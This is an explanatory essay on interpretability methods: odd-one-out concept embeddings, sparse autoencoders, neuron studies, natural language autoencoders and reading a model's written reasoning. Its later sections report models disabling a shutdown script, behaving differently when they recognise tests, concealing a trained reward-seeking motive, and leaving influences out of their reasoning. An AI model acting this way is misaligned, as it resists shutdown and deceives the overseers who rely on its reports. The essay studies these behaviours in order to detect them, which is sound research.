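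To fit the vectors, gradient descent starts from random numbers and maximises

$$\sum_{\text{choices}} \log P(\text{observed choice}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if},$$

where $x_{if}$ is object $i$'s score on dimension $f$. The first sum rewards good predictions. The second puts a price on every score above zero, and held-out choices determine how high to set the price, $\lambda$.

### Why these axes are easier to name

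The choices alone don't determine the axes, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. The ban on negative scores and the penalty on positive ones rule out most rotations. In the example, the banana lies on the food axis and the fire engine has no food score. Turning the food and red axes by 45° would give the fire engine a score of −0.85 on one of them, which isn't allowed. It would also increase the penalty, because the total size of the three objects' food and red scores would rise from 5.2 to 5.9.

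The penalty makes the embedding sparse, so most scores are close to zero. In Zheng and colleagues' embedding, the typical object had 14 non-zero scores out of 49. The objects that score highest on a dimension therefore tend to share something that most other objects lack. Since no score is negative, dimensions can't cancel each other out, and a score of zero just means that the object lacks the property. A principal component has both positive and negative scores, so a good name for it has to cover both ends.

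The penalty also merges duplicate columns, because one column with scores $\sqrt2$ times as large adds as much to every dot product as two identical columns but incurs only 71% of the penalty. Hinton's weight decay, by contrast, could split one function between two units.

### How many dimensions do people use?

Martin Hebart and colleagues published the main human study in 2020, using THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects. Covering every possible triplet would have taken more than a billion judgments. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) reports that the researchers collected 1.46 million from about 5,000 people online, started with 90 dimensions, and kept 49 after discarding those with low weights. Participants labeled most of these dimensions consistently, with names such as "food-related" or "red". Keeping only six to eleven dimensions per object preserved 95% to 99%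 of the embedding's performance.

On nearly the same data, Zheng and colleagues predicted 63.7% of new choices correctly. Guessing gets 33.3%, and always giving the most popular answer gets 67.3%, which is the most that any model of the average participant could achieve. Vectors derived from text reached only 49.3%. When they repeated the fit from different random starting values, Zheng and colleagues got 47 to 50 dimensions each time, but only about 39 had a close match in any given other run, so around ten depended on the starting values.

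*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people. The number of dimensions rose to 66, partly because mixed dimensions split, such as one that had combined plants with the colour green. Accuracy stayed at about 64%. People who saw the same triplet again after 16 to 20 other triplets repeated their choice 86% of the time, so much of the disagreement is between individuals. The embedding therefore describes an average that may fit nobody exactly.

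The number 66 also depends on the fitting method, so it isn't a fact about the mind. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) fitted the same judgments with a different method and reached almost the same accuracy with only 35 dimensions (63.97% against 64.12%). Gauthaman (2025) found that the variance in the judgments tails off gradually, following a power law, which is evidence against any small, complete set of dimensions.

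### GPT-3.5 and Gemini take the test

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the 4.7 million human triplets to GPT-3.5 as object names with short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. Both models are now several generations old. Accuracy levelled off at about 60 dimensions, and the researchers kept 66 for each model to match the human embedding.

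| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of held-out choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | |

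To name a dimension, ten of the researchers looked at its 12 highest-scoring images and each wrote down one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a label. This procedure is weak because the people naming the dimensions had a stake in the result, but the researchers also ran a useful control. They gave every object a random vector of 1,000 numbers, generated 4.7 million choices from those vectors, and fitted an embedding in the same way. They couldn't interpret its dimensions, so sparsity and non-negativity don't produce nameable dimensions on their own.

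Many dimensions resembled human ones, such as those for animals, food and electronics. GPT-3.5's embedding divided categories more finely, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. It had no colour dimensions, while the human embedding had one each for red, white, black and several other colours. The input probably explains part of this difference, because a dictionary definition of a fire engine needn't mention that it is red. When Du and colleagues fitted an embedding to Llama 3.1's vectors for detailed captions of the photographs, dimensions for colour and spatial layout appeared.

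The threshold of 0.4 is also generous. Two dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variance.

To compare the embeddings with brain data, the researchers used scans of four people looking at everyday scenes. Those pictures weren't in THINGS, so the researchers estimated each picture's 66 scores from the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They then used RSA to compare how the pictures were arranged in each embedding and in brain activity. GPT-3.5's embedding did about 60% as well as the human one, and Gemini's about 85%. The match was best in regions that respond to places, bodies and faces. When they instead fitted a regression to predict brain activity from the scores, GPT-3.5's embedding did 90% as well as the human one, and Gemini's nearly matched it. A regression can reweight the dimensions, much as a probe can, so it can compensate for differences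 that would lower the RSA score. Estimating the scores for all three embeddings from the same CLIP features may also have made the embeddings look more alike.

### Animals, cages and mesh

Dimensions that people give similar names can still differ. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, showed this with VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they simulated its choices. They recorded the activations just before its output for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they then took the two photographs whose activations had the largest dot product as the chosen pair.

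The embeddings come from a variant of the method in *VICE* (2022), which treats the scores as uncertain and assumes that most are near zero. The network's embedding has 70 dimensions and the human one has 68. Twelve participants labelled the network's dimensions, and many of the labels, such as "food", "round" and "green", would also have suited human dimensions.

Two raters then labelled each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what the object is or how people use it), mixed, or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, whereas the network relied more on visual and mixed ones. The same was true of four other networks, though less so of CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as images.

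Mahner and colleagues then checked in three ways whether the network's dimensions matched their labels. They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's score, generated new images that would score as high as possible, and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three checks largely supported the labels.

Comparing the network's dimensions directly with human ones revealed differences. The researchers took pairs of human and network dimensions that correlated strongly and looked for images that scored high on one and low on the other. Animals scored consistently high on the human animal dimension. On the network's version, some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Perhaps the network's dimension reflected textures and things that often appear in photographs of animals. A dimension for string-like objects had a similar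 problem. Heat maps and generated images mainly show what produces a high score, so they can easily miss the animals that score low.

To find out which dimensions most affected the choices, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated the probabilities. In the example with the strawberry, the banana and the fire engine, removing the food dimension lowers the probability that the fire engine is the odd one out from 69% to 19%, while removing the vehicle dimension changes nothing. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual and mixed ones for the network. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions, which a count of agreements would not have shown.

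This resembles an intervention on the network, but it changes only the fitted embedding. Du and colleagues made similar edits in two cases. When they removed the "protective" dimension from GPT-3.5's embedding, the embedding still predicted the same choice, now mainly because of a dimension for modern life. It is unknown whether GPT-3.5 itself would have relied on anything similar.

### Choices and internal vectors

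An embedding that predicts a model's choices may differ considerably from the model's internal vectors. Du and colleagues checked this for two open models, using 48 objects. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of objects twice, first from the model's choices and then from the cosines between its internal vectors.

| Correlation between similarities | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
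|---|---|---|
| Model's choices and its internal vectors | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Model's choices and people's choices | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Internal vectors and people's choices | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL looks much more human when judged by its choices than by its vectors. However, the vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, while the whole model made the choices. For Llama, the researchers averaged the last layer over all tokens. Other layers might have matched the choices better, so the low correlations don't prove that choices are a poor guide to internal representations in general. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from the larger LLaMA3-70B to predict human odd-one-out choices directly, and its predictions also fell short of the ceiling of about 68%.

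An odd-one-out embedding is also fitted to a single task, so it may not predict a model's answers to other kinds of question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how similar a language model takes objects to be in several ways. The similarities from the model's triplet judgments explained 80% of the variance in those from people's triplet judgments, but the figure was only 14% when the model rated pairs directly. For people, the different methods gave much the same structure. The study used an early model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

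The wording of the task can change the model's choices. Du and colleagues found a triplet where people chose by colour and GPT-3.5 didn't. When they added an instruction to focus on "red" or colour, GPT-3.5 made the same choice as people. It therefore had the colour information, although its embedding has no colour dimension.

### Can people read the dimensions?

People name the dimensions after the fitting, and two observers can choose very different names. Du and colleagues had a newer Gemini model name the same dimensions. Its labels agreed with the researchers' on fruit, weapons and insects, but it labelled their "round/curvature-related" dimension "obsolete technology" and their "disgusting/dirty" dimension "water infrastructure". They attributed the differences to the model's difficulty with abstraction. The differences could also mean that some dimensions have no single correct name.

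The intruder test measures whether a dimension is coherent without asking anyone to name it. The tester takes a few of the dimension's highest-scoring items, adds one that scores low, and asks people to find the one that doesn't belong. People can easily pick out "hammer" from "apple, pear, hammer, plum". If they do no better than chance, the high-scoring items probably have nothing in common that a person would notice. Researchers introduced the test in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of texts into themes. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that human evaluation is still scarce in topic modeling and names the cost of human annotators as a main obstacle to the test.

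The intruder test also works for other kinds of learned feature. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 people to find the intruder among four pieces of text, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and had three people answer each question. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tried a cheaper version on the features of sparse autoencoders, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the intruder. The model's accuracy correlated with people's but was lower, so it underestimated how interpretable the features were. The people were the paper's own authors, who did only a subset of the examples.

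The right answer can depend on context. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example "apple, orange, android", where the intruder is android if the context is fruit and orange if it is operating systems. Adding more items usually makes the context clear.

Passing the test also reveals little about the rest of a dimension. Anyone could spot a teapot among the top images of VGG-16's animal dimension without learning about the cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues partly allowed for this when they collected labels, by showing participants lower-ranked images as well as the highest-scoring ones.

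Predicting objects' scores on a dimension is harder and more informative. In the 2020 study of human judgments, participants saw example images from the high and low ends of an unnamed dimension and rated other objects along it. Riesenhuber reports that their ratings could predict how similar people would find pairs of those objects, so the participants must have understood the dimensions fairly well. Repeating this with VGG-16's dimensions would show whether people who call one of them "animal" also expect a cage to score high on it.

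## How embedding inspection compares with other ways of reading a model

Researchers can fit an embedding to a model's choices without access to its activations. If they have access, they can look for patterns in distances and directions, but they can also break the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, study individual neurons, or train a second model to describe an activation in words. Another method, which doesn't use activations, is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

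### Embedding viewers

Interactive viewers have made embedding inspection quick enough to do casually. Google released one of the best known, the Embedding Projector, in 2016. It plots vectors with PCA or t-SNE, and when the user clicks on a point, it lists that item's nearest neighbours in the full space. The list is useful because points that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space.

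It's harder to compare two models by inspecting their embeddings, since two plots of the same words can look different just because one is rotated. Angie Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings and found that they often needed such comparisons but made them slowly and unsystematically. Their viewer, the Embedding Comparator (2022), measures how much each item's nearest neighbours overlap between the two models and highlights the items that differ most. In case studies, it revealed words whose meaning had shifted after further training or over several decades of text. Fifteen participants compared embeddings faster with it, because they could browse the differences instead of looking up words they had thought of themselves. Emblaze, which Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues built after interviewing nine experts, animates the points as they move from one embedding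 to another and suggests groups worth a closer look. Experts using it made new observations about their embeddings.

Comparing embeddings can be fast but misleading. Rotating an embedding space leaves each point's nearest neighbours unchanged, but stretching it in one direction can change them, so a viewer that compares neighbour lists could show large differences between two models that behave identically. Jeon and colleagues' review found that people also misread embedding maps, often by comparing distances between clusters.

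### Sparse autoencoders

With a plot, someone has to notice the pattern. A sparse autoencoder proposes patterns of its own. It rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that can't be negative:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

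The second part of the loss is the same kind of penalty that made the odd-one-out dimensions easy to name. It keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features from a list of thousands or millions describe any one activation. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. (Newer versions often fix the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths.)

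Sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovery. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them and assessed the results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Researchers had used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, to extract a hidden goal, and to discover that a model was planning ahead. A probe could have detected any of these, but only after someone had thought to look for it.

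Sparse autoencoders have a poor record when researchers already know what they are looking for. One team predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did badly at removing knowledge from a model. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, largely because it recognised the tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than an ordinary steering vector. A likely reason for all these results is that a probe or steering vector is made from examples of the property being studied, while a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation from a few features,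 which may not include any for that property.

The team also regretted how it had measured progress. For months it had mainly tried to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what lowering it would let people do.

Circles and other curves cause a different problem. Engels and colleagues had to reassemble the circle of weekdays from several features, each covering part of it. A short calculation shows why the circle breaks up. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder uses one feature at a time. If the nearest feature's direction is at an angle $\varphi$ from the point, the best reconstruction misses by $\sin\varphi$. With $N$ evenly spaced features, the average squared error is

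$$\frac12 - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}.$$

Four features leave 18% of the variance unexplained, 12 leave 2.3% and 24 leave 0.6%. Doubling the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger autoencoder will keep adding features for ever narrower parts of the day, and we can learn little from their number about how the model represents time. Three directions 120° apart could reconstruct every point exactly if two could be active at once. But a point halfway between two of them would need a strength of 1 on both, which doubles the penalty.

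The list of the autoencoder's features includes one for "around 3 a.m." and another for "around 4 a.m.", but doesn't show that they belong to the same circle. Comparing the features' directions can recover the circle. This comparison is embedding inspection applied to the autoencoder.

### Neurons and circuits

People who study neurons work with the original model, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates it. In a transformer, each neuron computes one number from the current activation and adds that number, times a fixed vector, back into the activation. Rotating an embedding's coordinates can leave every output unchanged, but rotating the neurons would change the outputs, for the same reason as in Hinton's family-tree network. The question of whether a particular neuron means something therefore has a definite answer, although the answer may be no.

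For years, most researchers thought individual neurons could not be interpreted directly. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. On this view, researchers had to separate the concepts before studying them, and sparse autoencoders were the main tool for doing so.

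In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this was a misreading, one he had shared. In 2019 he had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% after the changes. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed cars with something unrelated.

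Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons expanding to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

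These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain some of the difference, but the difference is so large that the standard for "interpretable" has probably changed too.

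The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. A neuron for Colorado won't fire on almost all random text, and its description might do worse on passages about Utah. Two other results are stronger. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, and agents wrote passages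 that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models. The measurement counted how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
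| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow (from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the number needed rises because larger models have so many more neurons. According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues left untouched the group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

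Neither count settles whether neurons are legible. Even if each of 286,000 neurons were clear, nobody could read them all for every token. The count matters more for circuits, the chains of neurons and attention heads that carry a computation from input to output. Nanda and colleagues could describe the whole circuit for modular addition because 433 neurons closely followed simple formulas. Reading those neurons one by one can miss the circle, because each neuron is a wave and the circle appears only when one considers several together.

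Part of the disagreement about mixed neurons may come from looking at their inputs instead of their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the activation. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

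Researchers used the J-lens to find out what a neuron contributes. The lens applies one linear map per layer to translate a vector into words the model associates with it. Each map comes from averaging, over many positions in text, how the model's computation responds to small changes. Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version of the lens gives clearer readings, mainly by discarding the positions that produce poor ones.

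In practical tests, neurons have much the same strengths as sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training.

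### Activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses and reconstructs activations, but the compressed version is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers replace a token's input embedding with an activation from the target, and the verbalizer writes a description. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

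$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\rVert^2.$$

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 means the description does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as an input embedding and so writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to track in many snippets of text, then trained both modules on pairs of summaries and activations. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, which gave the verbalizer a higher reward for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. Final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

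This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two modules could have learned a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also used five tests with known answers, such as whether a description revealed a user's occupation when the text implied it. Results improved with training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes modestly, as when Claude Opus 4.6's score on one test rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests mainly compare NLAs with each other.

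The strongest argument for the method is that it can reveal problems nobody would have known to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

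Researchers can also edit descriptions to try to change a model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. The edit may only have made those words more likely, but a second experiment is less open to this objection. The model was asked to pick a random odd number but was also told that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always picked an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, although the new wording contained no request for them. However, the effect was fragile,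 and the underlying behaviour didn't appear in the public version of the model.

### Thoughts that the model doesn't write down

NLAs have attracted most attention for detecting evaluation awareness, meaning that a model treats its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding where the model never mentioned being tested, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers counted a transcript if the NLA's description at any of 50 random tokens indicated a test.

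Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually took the situation to be, but they changed as expected. They rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards being tested, fell when they steered away, and stayed the same or fell when they made the test questions more realistic. The percentages are only useful for comparison, since sampling 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. Sampling can also miss a great deal. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the idea of being tested came up more often in the model's written reasoning than in the descriptions, and even descriptions taken right beside such a passage did not reflect it.

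In another experiment, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue whatever it believed its graders would reward, and to hide this motive. The motive produced dozens of odd behaviours, including a fondness for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic found that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but agents with other tools did so in less than 3%. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model described individual behaviours but not the motive.

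### Invented details

The descriptions are often wrong. For the rabbit couplet, one included the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a specific chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking a single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

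If the verbalizer mentions a jacket that isn't in the text, anyone can easily catch the error by comparing the description with the text, but an invented motive is harder to catch. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may draw conclusions from an activation that the target model never drew. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

The objective also shares a weakness with the control agents' planners. Squared error gives little weight to directions with little variance, however much the model depends on them. With Llama's shuffled weekdays, for example, a description that left out the new order would have a smaller error than one that left out the ordinary order, even though the model's answers followed the new order.

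NLAs also require a lot of computation. Raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so covering a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

An NLA doesn't show the geometry of a model's representations. Its description might mention August, but it wouldn't reveal that August lies between July and September on a circle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that NLAs also don't reveal how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model uses.

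### Written reasoning

The easiest method is to read what the model writes while it works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying this first and gives an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down after requesting the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down". Its written reasoning described an attempt to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although the behaviour looked like resistance to human control. When the DeepMind team tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team formed and causally tested its hypothesis without inspecting any activations.

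Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Gemma 4 31B needed it to count several days ahead in a redefined week, but could count ahead in the ordinary calendar immediately, leaving no reasoning to read. As models improve, they can do more tasks without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

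A model may also omit something that influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for the reward but never mentioned the reward. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, outweighed the feature for the tool's result. The activations contained an explanation missing from the model's text, but the researchers accepted it only after this second method confirmed it.

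### The methods side by side

Unlike a probe, none of these methods needs labelled examples of the property it finds.

| Method | Needed in advance | Can it reveal the unexpected? | Does it test what the model uses? | Cost at scale | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding inspection | A choice of items, and often of prompts | Yes, if someone notices the pattern | No, it needs a separate intervention | Low | Taking a shape made by the plotting method for the model's own |
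| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations | Yes, its main strength | Only if researchers also change the features | High to train, low per token | Splitting one curve into many features, or missing a rare concept |
| Neurons and circuits | Texts that make neurons fire | Yes | Yes, when researchers switch neurons off | No extra model to train, but a great many neurons to trace | Naming a neuron after its strongest examples alone |
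| Natural language autoencoder | Many activations and some written summaries | Yes, and in plain words | Only if researchers edit the descriptions | Very high | Inventing details |
| Written reasoning | Nothing | Yes, if the model writes it down | Only if researchers change the prompt and the behaviour follows | Very low | Omitting what influenced the answer |

Embedding inspection is the only method in the table that mainly shows how items relate to one another. The others are better at showing what is present at one point in one text, such as whether a model represents that it is being tested, and plotting embeddings would help little with that. Finding out why a planner gets stuck on the wrong side of a wall, however, requires measuring distances between embeddings.

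### Where the laboratories put their effort

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The next day, Neel Nanda, the modular addition study's first author, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He described a move to problems that matter for safety and that researchers can study on current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, try the simplest methods first, and limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, often about two weeks. The team also reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which it still considers useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

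Some readers objected. One argued that the most important discoveries rarely begin with an explanation of how they will be useful, and that nobody could have given such an explanation in advance for Newton's or Darwin's work. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but expects too many researchers to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction a year later. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Another is the growing number of real incidents to explain, including attacks on other people's computer systems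 and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team still does some basic research.

Full reverse-engineering still has supporters, as essays from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, show. If neurons are as easy to interpret as he believes, the DeepMind team may have given up on reverse-engineering too early.

Research on embedding geometry is in a weaker position under the new priorities, because much of it uses small networks. DeepMind's team accepts projects on toy models and very small language models, such as the smallest GPT-2, only with a more convincing argument than usual that the results will matter. The team counts understanding as a contribution if the explanation leads to a prediction that could fail. The planning work by You et al. meets that requirement, because replacing the misleading distance measure made the planner succeed far more often. A plot of the months in a circle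 would meet it only if someone also predicted how changing the circle would affect the model's behavior.
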